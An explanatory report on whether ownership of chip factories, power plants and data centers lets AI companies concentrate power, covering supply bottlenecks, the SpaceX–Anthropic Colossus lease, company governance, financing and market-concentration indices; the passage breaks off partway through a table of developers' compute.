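# Concentration of power through AI companies' ownership of chip factories, power plants and other infrastructure

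## How AI depends on chip factories and electricity

In August 2026 SpaceX, the rocket company that also oversees the AI developer xAI, committed to building its own chip factory in Grimes County, Texas. The first phase of the plant, Terafab, will cost more than $16.8 billion and will combine processor production, memory production and packaging in one facility, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026). Owning such a factory may give an AI company only a steadier supply of parts, or it may give the company influence over who else can build advanced AI. It is unclear how far that influence could grow into power over everyone else.

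Companies that train AI have mostly bought their chips from chip companies and their electricity from utilities, but some now build, buy or reserve the factories and power plants themselves. The worry is that this could concentrate power, so that a few people can make decisions that affect many and others can do little to stop them. Whether this could happen depends first on what AI needs, who supplies it and how fast the supply can grow.

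### From quartz to a working model

AI models run on specialised chips made from silicon. Refiners produce very pure silicon from quartz, and wafer makers such as Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in Japan grow it into crystals and slice them into thin discs. Other minerals go into the equipment that supplies the chips with electricity. According to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 summary from the International Energy Agency, some of that equipment depends on a few producers, notably in China, and trade restrictions have already affected several of the minerals.

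A chip factory, or fab, uses light to print circuit patterns onto wafers. The Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest patterns. A company that owns a fab still needs these machines. For example, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, has announced that ASML and other equipment makers will speed up their shipments to Terafab, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*.

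Most companies that design AI chips don't own a chip factory, or fab. Nvidia and Google send their designs to foundries, which make chips for other companies, and mainly to TSMC in Taiwan. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a 2024 essay from *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimates that one of TSMC's largest fabs costs around $20 billion and starts work on 100,000 wafers a month.

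A fast processor sits idle unless data reaches it quickly, so it needs high-bandwidth memory right beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory by stacking memory chips. TSMC, Intel and others then join the stacks to the processor, a step called advanced packaging.

Server makers such as Dell mount the finished modules in racks. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 processors and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. An AI data center consists of thousands of racks and their cooling equipment. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the developer Crusoe's data center for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion, and its electricity use as equal to Seattle's. Its planned computing power is more than 250 times that of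 the machine that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023.

Data centers get their electricity from utilities over the public grid, from gas plants on the site, or from both. The plan for the Abilene data center was to start on its own gas generators and connect to the grid as it grew. Epoch AI expected AI data centers across the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, and 30 gigawatts is about 5% of the country's average generating capacity. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are at the end of this supply chain. They train the most capable models and run them for customers.

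The scarcest input limits the output of the whole supply chain. Processors are useless without memory, as are finished modules without electricity. A bottleneck is an input that producers need and cannot soon replace or get from another supplier, and which input is the bottleneck changes over time. Aschenbrenner expected memory and packaging to limit the number of AI chips before fabs did, because the world had little capacity for these AI-specific steps to begin with. He was right about memory, as the IEA reports a shortage that it expects to last until at least the end of 2027.

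### Why compute matters

Compute is the capacity to run AI calculations, and a developer needs it first to train a model. A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters. During training, software feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts each next fragment of a word, and nudges all the parameters to shrink the error. A common rule of thumb for the arithmetic is

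$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of word fragments in the training text. Doubling both the model and the text therefore quadruples the cost.

Developers pay for more compute because a model's error falls along a fairly regular curve as compute rises, and models with lower error have generally been better at programming, reasoning and many other tasks. Nobody has derived this curve from first principles, and it flattens, so each further reduction in error takes a multiple of the compute already used. Better data and training methods also lower the error, so the developer with the most chips does not automatically have the best model. Every frontier developer still relies on large numbers of chips, however. Epoch AI found that the compute behind frontier models grows about fivefold a year. xAI trained Grok 4 on about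 100,000 H100-equivalents, each equal to the rated performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Two years of fivefold annual growth would multiply that number by 25, to 2.5 million.

After training a model, a company can use the same chips to run it. The number of copies it can run at once is its total compute divided by the compute each copy needs. For example, if one copy needs ten H100-equivalents, a company with 2.5 million can run 250,000 copies at once, while a rival with an equally good model and a tenth of the chips can run 25,000. If the copies write software or do research, the first company has ten times the workforce. More compute also improves each copy's work, because the model can reason for longer before it answers. The IEA estimates that reasoning and agentic tasks (those in which the model carries out many steps by itself) can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as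 a simple text reply.

Rising efficiency is a real reason to doubt that today's owners of compute will keep their position. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, so a modest data center can soon do what a giant one did recently. But if every owner gets these savings, the ratio between a large owner's capacity and a small one's stays the same, and that ratio is what matters when they compete.

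### Why supply grows slowly

SpaceX and Tesla, partners in Terafab, aim for volume chip production by the third quarter of 2028, about two years after the Texas announcement. Musk called that schedule "very aggressive" and put "big error bars" on it, according to Reuters' *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk* (2026). His caution seems justified, since TSMC, which has decades of experience, broke ground on its first Arizona fab in 2021 and didn't reach volume production there until late 2024.

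Data centers take less time to build than chip factories. Epoch AI estimates about two years for the Abilene data center, and xAI reportedly finished its first Colossus site in 122 days. Adding electricity supply quickly is harder. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that an efficient gas plant takes about two years to build and a large nuclear plant takes a decade. Orders for gas turbines then rose 70% in 2025, so a buyer who has not already reserved a turbine will probably wait longer than two years for a gas plant.

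The wait for a grid connection depends on the site. A site beside spare capacity can connect fairly soon, while one that needs a new high-voltage line must wait for permits and construction. Aschenbrenner estimated that American permitting and utility rules stretch energy projects from a few years to a decade or more. To avoid the wait, many developers plan to generate power from gas on their own land, although the IEA calculates that a reliable supply then requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand. Only about a fifth of these American projects had begun clearing land or building when the IEA counted them, and the agency doubts that on-site generation will always save time.

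Companies cannot remove these delays by spending more. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that the company still had "demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). When supply is this short, a company that reserved turbines or memory early has secured equipment that an equally rich rival cannot buy this year at any reasonable price.

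The IEA, which tracks construction by satellite, found that the capacity of dedicated AI data centers had more than tripled in 18 months. This was probably partly because chipmakers could switch existing factories from other products to AI chips, which Aschenbrenner estimates took up less than a tenth of TSMC's most advanced production in 2024. As AI's share grows, less capacity is left to switch. But high prices give every supplier a reason to expand, so an advantage based only on scarcity could well fade within several years.

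### The forecast and the spending

Aschenbrenner predicted that each new model would need a giant cluster of chips, "soon giant new power plants, and eventually giant new chip fabs". He estimated that TSMC would need to build dozens of fabs to meet demand at the end of the decade, and feared that the company might not even try. He also worried that the United States would build too few power plants, driving its data centers to Middle Eastern autocracies. He projected that worldwide AI investment would be roughly $500 billion in 2026.

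That now looks low. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84% more than a year before, and Fitzgerald puts their planned spending for the full year at $720 billion to $740 billion. The total is nearly three times that of two years ago, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*. Not all of this spending goes to AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the quarter.

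Broader estimates of spending are larger, but they overlap and cannot be added together. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that capital spending by nine American and Chinese cloud companies will reach $957 billion in 2026 and exceed $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Dell'Oro, another research firm, expects worldwide data center spending to pass $1 trillion in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026).

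The five American hyperscalers, or very large data center owners (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), have committed more than $3 trillion for later years to leases, buildings, energy and equipment, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى تخصص 3 تريليونات دولار للإنفاق على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Few newcomers could match this, but the spending has also made these companies more dependent on outside investors. Amazon, Google and Meta each paid out more cash in the third quarter than they took in, and the IEA judges that the buildout now needs large sums from capital markets. Investors can react harshly. According to Chittum, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $500 billion in market value the day after it reported its results.

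### What counts as concentration of power

Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 profile for the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a future in which a handful of people make all the important decisions. Hadshar points out that large undertakings have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Workers can refuse, strike or talk to the press, which limits what their employers can do. An owner of enough capable AI systems could do without most of these workers, and would then no longer face that check or pay their wages. The supply chain matters to this political argument because compute determines how many such systems an owner can run.

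Hadshar does not treat this outcome as settled. The number of frontier companies might grow, competition might give everyone access to ever better models, and people who hold power today will fight to keep it. The end state she describes is far more extreme than ordinary concentration of power. A company would hold concentrated power long before it decided everything, for example if it alone could decide which hospitals, newspapers and ministries may use advanced AI, with no rival for them to turn to and no court able to overrule it.

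Concentrated power is different from a concentrated market, though people often confuse the two. In a concentrated market, few companies sell a product and buyers may pay too much for it, but the sellers need not control anything else. ASML has almost no competition in its most advanced machines, yet the Dutch government decides whether it may ship them to China. Concentrated power is also different from great wealth. Hadshar puts the combined fortune of the three richest men at around $1 trillion, which buys a great deal of influence, but they still need other people to sell to them, work for them and uphold their contracts. A general who commands an army may hold concentrated power on a modest salary.

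Technical leadership means having the best model. The lead may last only months, and Hadshar grants that very good AI does not by itself put anyone in charge of a government. A market position, a fortune and a technical lead can each help someone gain concentrated power, and an owner of chip factories and power plants might have all three. But power remains dispersed, however large the company, if customers can switch to rivals able to supply them and a court can reverse the owner's decision when many others oppose it.

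## Owning AI infrastructure and controlling it

A company can own a data center and have little say over what happens in it. SpaceX owns Colossus 1 in Memphis, Tennessee, but since May 2026 it has rented all its computing capacity to Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with SpaceX's Grok. Anthropic decides what to run on the chips, and SpaceX decides who can use them next. Lenders and governments can also influence how a data center is used, though they act at very different speeds.

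### Who can decide what

The legal owner decides who may use the building and the chips once existing contracts end, and whether to expand, refit or sell them. The owner's staff can also cut the electricity or the network connection within minutes. A contract can make that unlawful, but a court may take months to award damages, which don't restore the lost computing time. It can be hard to tell who the owner is. Epoch AI notes that outside investors own part of some of xAI's data centers through joint ventures or special purpose vehicles (companies that exist to hold a particular asset).

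The company renting the chips decides from hour to hour what they do, and can switch them from training a new model to serving customers on the same day. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so they make most of their decisions about compute as renters.

The developer decides how a model behaves and who may have a copy. It can adjust a model within days, but building a new one takes months. The developer is often also the tenant, but not always. Microsoft, for example, runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud for its own customers. Epoch AI points out in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI gets part of the revenue but has no operational control over those machines.

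A lender has little control while the borrower keeps paying, although the loan agreement may forbid the borrower to sell the chips or borrow more without the lender's consent. After a missed payment, the lender can usually demand full repayment and try to seize the chips if they are collateral. This process takes weeks at best, and far longer if the borrower files for bankruptcy.

The state can override all of these parties. Virginia's utility regulator approved a rule for data centers and other customers of more than 25 megawatts. From January 2027, they must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the grid capacity they reserve, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. Such rules take months to write and then bind owners for years. A minister or president can act within a day, but courts can reverse the decision. The US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain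 risk, and in August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026).

A slow check on an owner's power may come after the harm is done. If an owner can stop a hospital's AI service today, the hospital may give in to the owner's demands even if it would win in court next year.

### Dependence and the right to decide

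The sociologist Richard Emerson gave a simple account of when one party has power over another in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He wrote it as

$$P_{AB} = D_{BA},$$

where $P_{AB}$ is the power of A over B, meaning how much resistance from B A can overcome, and $D_{BA}$ is how much B depends on A. B's dependence grows with the value B places on what A supplies, and shrinks as B finds other places to get it. Electricity is vital to a data center, but a power company has little power over one that could switch to another supplier tomorrow.

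In Emerson's account, both parties hold this power. A landlord needs rent and a tenant needs space, so each can hurt the other, and the one who needs the deal less has the advantage. The weaker party can improve its position by learning to do with less, finding other suppliers or making itself more valuable to the stronger one. It can also join the stronger party's other customers in refusing to negotiate separately.

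In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart define ownership as the right to make the decisions that a contract leaves open. Some always remain, because no contract can cover every future situation. If a rental contract fixes the price and the number of chips but omits maintenance, for example, the owner may close a data hall to install new cooling equipment in the tenant's busiest month. The longer and more detailed the contract, the less ownership is worth in this sense, and a 15-year lease that settled everything would leave the owner almost no decisions to make.

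These definitions can lead to different conclusions. If there were a glut of chips, an owner would have the right to turn a customer away but no power over that customer, who could rent elsewhere. ASML, on the other hand, has power over chipmakers without owning their factories. How much power a data center's owner has over a tenant therefore depends on which decisions the contract leaves to the owner and how much those decisions could hurt the tenant.

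### The terms of the Colossus rental

Anthropic announced the deal on May 6, describing more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips, roughly a quarter of what it estimates Anthropic was using in total at the end of 2025. By June the deal included part of a neighbouring data center, Colossus II. Anthropic was to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for about 325,000 chips, and after three months either company could end the deal on 90 days' notice. These terms come from the companies' filings, which the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compares in *Anthropic and SpaceX*.

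Musk said SpaceX had agreed only to a 180-day lease, and that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's". The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* points out that SpaceX's filing did not mention a six-month lease. But although the deal could last three years, either company could end it after three months plus 90 days' notice, or about 180 days, so Musk and the filing may well have been describing the same terms.

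The companies then enlarged the deal. In October Anthropic reported that it might spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by some point in 2029. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. There are now two agreements. The companies cannot give notice to end one before January 2027 or the other before March 2027, so the earliest they can leave is early April 2027 for the first and the end of May 2027 for the second. Under the June terms, either company could have left by early November 2026.

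Anthropic can use the chips while the agreements last, but SpaceX keeps the right to decide what happens to them afterwards, which may be in only four months. In Grossman and Hart's terms, this makes SpaceX's ownership worth much more than it would be under a long lease. It is less clear how many day-to-day decisions the agreements settle. SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, that it did not have to file them, and the terms it has described mainly cover price, capacity and exit.

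### If one side broke off now

If SpaceX gave notice on both agreements as soon as it could, Anthropic would lose the first block of capacity in April and the rest by June. The loss would be severe. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts in the third quarter of 2026, while its total compute and infrastructure expense was $9.9 billion. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but SpaceX received about $5.03 billion that quarter from a "Customer B", which Bloomberg has identified as Anthropic. The short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity on long contracts, so it was probably well under half of Anthropic's total capacity.

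Anthropic would keep its models, because it can store copies elsewhere and run them at Google or Amazon, but it would lack spare chips to run them on. It could slow its research, limit what customers may use or try to outbid other tenants. It has the money to outbid them. *Anthropic After the IPO* reports that the company estimates it kept about $117 billion from its sale of shares in November (Zinner, 2026). But money is little help when nobody has spare chips, and Epoch AI found that hourly rental prices had already risen about 30% by May. A few months of rationing might also do lasting damage. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its compute bills stay fixed, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

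If Anthropic left instead, SpaceX would lose $3.1 billion a month. SpaceX told the SEC in June that the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" because of the shortage, or that it could use the chips for its own models. The shortage is real, and Google already rents from SpaceX. But SpaceX had a reason to sound confident, because it was arguing that it did not depend on Anthropic and so did not have to file the contracts. Another tenant, the developer Reflection AI, pays $150 million a month, according to *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX would need about twenty more tenants of that size to replace Anthropic.

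It is also unclear whether SpaceX could make good use of Colossus 1 itself. Its engineers ran into delays and mismatched chips when they tried to connect the site to its other data centers, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). SpaceX has also come to rely on the rent. Customer B supplied 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter. By late November, renting compute to Anthropic and Google brought in more than half of SpaceX's income, and Musk warned that renting might pay better than developing new AI, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

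Each company could therefore hurt the other badly. Anthropic's position seems weaker in the short run, because its customers would lose service at once, while SpaceX would lose money and could recover part of it by finding new tenants. With that bargaining power, SpaceX could threaten to give notice unless Anthropic paid a higher price, up to the amount Anthropic would lose during the gap. Emerson's definition doesn't limit such demands to money, and a landlord in this position could also ask for a say in which customers its tenant serves. But the threat is only credible if SpaceX can do without the rent, which has become harder as the deal has grown.

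### After two years of building alternatives

By December 2028 Anthropic should have far more capacity elsewhere. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that its draft filing listed commitments of $111 billion to Google's cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's, plus more than $160 billion for Google-designed chips through Broadcom. Anthropic's firm long-term commitments rise from $29.2 billion in 2027 to $44.4 billion in 2028, while SpaceX's full rate is about $37 billion a year. Cape Fear Advisors assume Anthropic would give up the SpaceX rental first, since it is expensive and easy to leave.

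This may overstate how free Anthropic would be. An alternative supplier helps only if it has capacity that Anthropic isn't already using, and demand might have absorbed all of it. Some of the capacity may also never become available. Of Anthropic's commitments of about $895 billion, about $214 billion can be cancelled or depends on conditions such as a supplier getting financing or permits. Nearly all of that falls due after September 2027.

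SpaceX would have had two years to find other tenants, but its chips would be two years older and the shortage might have ended. Its power over Anthropic will probably shrink. Anthropic would then depend more on Google and Amazon, which also develop competing models. That would still be an improvement for Anthropic, because losing one supplier would do less damage and the others would gain by replacing it. If all its suppliers withdrew at once, Anthropic would be in more trouble than it is with SpaceX today.

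### Who controls the owner

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors can dismiss the chief executive. Many technology founders have weakened this check by keeping shares with extra votes.

| Company | Who controls the shareholder vote | Share of votes | Main internal check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 85.1% (May 2026) | None that Musk cannot outvote |
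| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% (2025) | None that Zuckerberg cannot outvote |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | About 52% together (2025) | Neither has a majority alone |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, through one share | 50.1% (November 2026) | A trust elects four of seven directors |

When SpaceX filed to go public, Musk held 93.6% of its Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, and 12.3% of its Class A shares, which carry one vote each, according to investingLive (2026). These percentages imply that he owned about half of all the shares. Class B holders also elect a majority of the board, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026). Only they can remove Musk, so he can lose his job only if he votes for his own removal, as critical fund managers wrote in a letter described by Fortune (2026). If Musk decides to take Colossus back from Anthropic, the other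 shareholders cannot overrule him.

Zuckerberg's position at Meta is similar, although he holds only about 14% of its stock, according to the company's 2025 proxy statement. At Alphabet, Page and Brin must agree, because the remaining shareholders can decide the vote if the two split.

Anthropic's co-founders jointly hold a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits, but the general vote elects only three of the seven directors. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

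The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, elects the other four directors. The trust has five seats for trustees, who choose their own successors and may not profit directly from Anthropic stock. On paper, the trustees could elect a board majority to dismiss the chief executive against the founders' wishes.

For one of the trust's four seats, though, a board committee can refuse the trust's choice of director, or a removal that doesn't allege misconduct, and put the question to Anthropic's employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news report. So in a dispute the founders could have three directors and the trust three, with the employees deciding who fills the last seat. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That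 seems right, but the committee would have to object first. The agreement that governs the trust was not public in early October, according to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, so outsiders could not check whether there were other ways to bypass the trust.

Formal control can also fail when the people a company depends on refuse to cooperate. OpenAI's board had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but it took him back within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Anthropic's trustees would face the same problem if they tried to remove a popular founder. Musk would too if most of SpaceX's engineers objected to an order, but the engineers would risk their jobs, and no shareholder could protect them.

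### What lenders and suppliers can demand

A founder with 85% of a company's votes can still lose a data center to a bank if the company defaults on its loan. In a 1992 paper on financial contracts, Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton took the idea that ownership is the right to make decisions about an asset and extended it to debt. Under an ordinary loan, the borrower gives up little of that right while it makes its payments, but it can lose all of it to the lender if it defaults.

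CoreWeave, one of the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, owns a great many chips, but its largest customers may have more power over it than it has over them. It owed more than $56 billion in data center lease payments over about ten years, while Microsoft and Nvidia supplied over 70% of its revenue, according to a paper by Advait Arun of the Center for Public Enterprise that Utility Dive describes. If either customer stopped paying, CoreWeave might struggle to pay its landlords.

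Nvidia also supplies CoreWeave, and deals of this kind are common. A chipmaker invests in a cloud company or an AI developer, which uses the money to buy or rent the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker then reports a sale that it partly funded. Everyone gets their money back if AI earns enough, but otherwise the chipmaker loses both its investment and its customer.

Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic's stock in a private sale, according to Zinner. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance the rent and now owns about $1 billion of the stock. AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and paid half of that early.

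None of these new shares carries a vote on general matters. The suppliers' influence comes from their contracts, which determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Zinner cautions that there is no sign in these terms that a supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. AMD's terms give Anthropic a reason to install AMD's chips, but this influence is mild, and Anthropic can weigh it against offers from AMD's competitors. Such financing can even spread power, because it lets developers without a rich parent company obtain chips. Nvidia, for example, has good reason to keep many customers in business, because it would otherwise depend on a few hyperscalers that design their own chips.

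The danger is greater for the financial system as a whole. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and warned that trouble in one place was becoming more likely to spread. The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It estimates the hyperscalers' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, including debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026).

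These sums don't put lenders in charge of Google or Microsoft. Both companies earn large profits outside AI, and their bondholders have no vote and can't seize assets while the companies pay interest on time. A credit squeeze would hit smaller owners first. Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost closed to companies without substantial income from other sources, and predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 small AI cloud companies. He runs a competitor and may be exaggerating. But banks rarely want to run data centers, so after a wave of defaults they would look for buyers, and the companies that already own the most infrastructure would be the most able to pay.

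## How concentrated each layer of supply is

If small cloud companies fail and larger ones buy their data centers, fewer companies will own the world's AI compute. Economists usually measure such a change with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the sellers' market shares:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2,$$

where each $s$ is one seller's share in percent. A single seller with the whole market gives 100², or 10,000, while a thousand equal sellers give 10.

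Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory, with market shares of about 57%, 22% and 21%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared shares, is 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. Dividing 10,000 by this number gives 2.4, so the market is as concentrated as one with 2.4 sellers of equal size. If the two smaller companies merged, the HHI would rise to 5,098.

US antitrust agencies call a market highly concentrated if its HHI is above 1,800, which corresponds to between five and six equal sellers. Before 2023 the threshold was 2,500. High concentration is not itself illegal, but the agencies presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market is harmful if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points.

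### From AI models to lithography machines

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the HHI for each stage of AI supply, using the figures available in July 2026.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of AI models | 19% (largest provider) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud services | 63% (top three) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
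| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest maker) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1 |

Supply is least concentrated for the AI models that customers use and most concentrated for the machines that print chips. Akimitsu argues that public debate about competition in AI has focused on models, the least concentrated layer.

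The figure for models is the least reliable of these. It comes from a single day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many companies' models. It leaves out people who use ChatGPT directly and businesses that buy Claude straight from Anthropic. Chinese models whose weights anyone can download accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's traffic, which suggests that its users are unusually keen on cheap models and willing to switch. The true index for models is probably higher, though it is hard to tell by how much.

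Akimitsu marks the model and cloud figures as proxies. The cloud figure is a proxy because it measures revenue from all cloud services, not the AI chips each company has installed. The memory and packaging shares are market research firms' estimates. Only ASML's share doesn't have to be estimated, because no other company makes its most advanced machines.

When a source groups small sellers together, Akimitsu leaves out the squares of their market shares, so the true index is higher than the calculated one. This makes little difference in the most concentrated layers. TSMC does 90% of advanced packaging, and if a single company did the other 10%, the index would rise only from 8,100 to 8,200.

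For several other steps, Akimitsu reports only the leading share. Nvidia supplies about 86% of AI chips, and that share alone would contribute 7,396 points to the index. Factories in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced processors. China produces about 99% of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips, for an index of 9,804 if one counts countries instead of companies. U.S. antitrust agencies can block a merger between two American cloud companies, but they can't break up a Chinese refining industry or create a competitor to ASML.

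Akimitsu's paper gives no concentration index for electricity. The wait to connect to the grid limits supply, and for a typical new American power plant it has grown from under two years in 2008 to about five.

### When an input gets expensive, and when it runs out

A supplier with no competitors can raise its price, but the effect on its customers depends on how much of their costs it accounts for. Akimitsu writes this as

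$$\frac{\partial \ln C}{\partial \ln p_i} = \theta_i,$$

where $C$ is the cost of making one unit of a product, $p_i$ is the price of input $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the input's share of the cost. If an input makes up a thousandth of a chip's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises the cost of the chip by a thousandth of a percent. Even if the price doubled, the chip would cost only about 0.1% more. But if the input were unavailable, the factory could not make the chip at any price.

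China began to require export licences for gallium in 2023 and banned its export to the United States in 2024. The price outside China rose sharply, but the main risk for chipmakers was being unable to get gallium at all, because it is such a small part of a chip's cost that they could easily pay the higher price.

Akimitsu makes this argument about minerals, and it applies only partly to the inputs that AI companies might want to own. Memory and packaging make up a considerable part of an AI chip's cost, so their suppliers can also hurt customers by raising prices. Electricity is in between, because it is the largest single expense of running a model once the hardware is in place but is small compared with the cost of the hardware. A data center could probably survive a doubling of its electricity bill, but it can't run without power. For the same reason, refusing to supply a rival, one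 form of what economists call foreclosure, can do more damage than overcharging it.

### Who owns the chips

Cloud revenue is a poor guide to who owns AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates ownership directly. It estimates that the five American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of these came from TPUs, the chips Google designs itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

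These are estimates, because companies rarely publish how many chips they have. Epoch AI first estimates how many chips exist, mainly from chipmakers' revenue and average prices, and then divides them among owners. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data center revenue, and financial analysts have estimated how much each of them buys. Epoch AI checks those estimates against the companies' capital spending. For example, analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data center sales, but that would have meant Nvidia chips were a shrinking part of Meta's spending in 2025, when Meta was expanding in AI. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%. It credits Google with TPUs and Amazon with Amazon's own chips.

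Epoch AI estimates the margin of error by running a simulation many times, each time drawing the uncertain inputs at random from a plausible range. It reports the median result and a range that covers 90% of the results, which for Google's TPUs is 3.1 million to 4.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that two owners' ranges can overlap even when it is fairly clear which has more, because a mistake about Nvidia's total sales would move both owners' numbers in the same direction.

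The ranges don't allow for errors in the data. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, inflating the world total by about 5%. It had earlier put the five companies' share at about two-thirds. Taking 5% off the total would raise that to about 70%, so the correction may explain most of the difference. An error of this size is half as large as the increase since early 2024, though it would probably affect the earlier figure too.

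The ownership series stopped at the end of 2025 because Epoch AI had not finalised its numbers for the next quarter. More recent evidence on concentration is mixed. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales to other customers grew faster than its sales to the five hyperscalers, whose share fell to slightly over half. But Broadcom, which produces TPUs for Google, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. That is about half of the TPU compute Google owned at the end of 2025. Google may not keep all of it, because Anthropic has also ordered TPUs.

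A 71% share for five companies doesn't make the market highly concentrated by the agencies' standard. If Google has 25% and the other four split the remaining 46% equally, the HHI is about 1,150. A less even split among those four would raise it, though probably not above the threshold of 1,800.

### Who uses them

The ranking changes if one asks who runs models on the chips. Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 cover five developers, in millions of H100-equivalents:

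| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Share of 16 million in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
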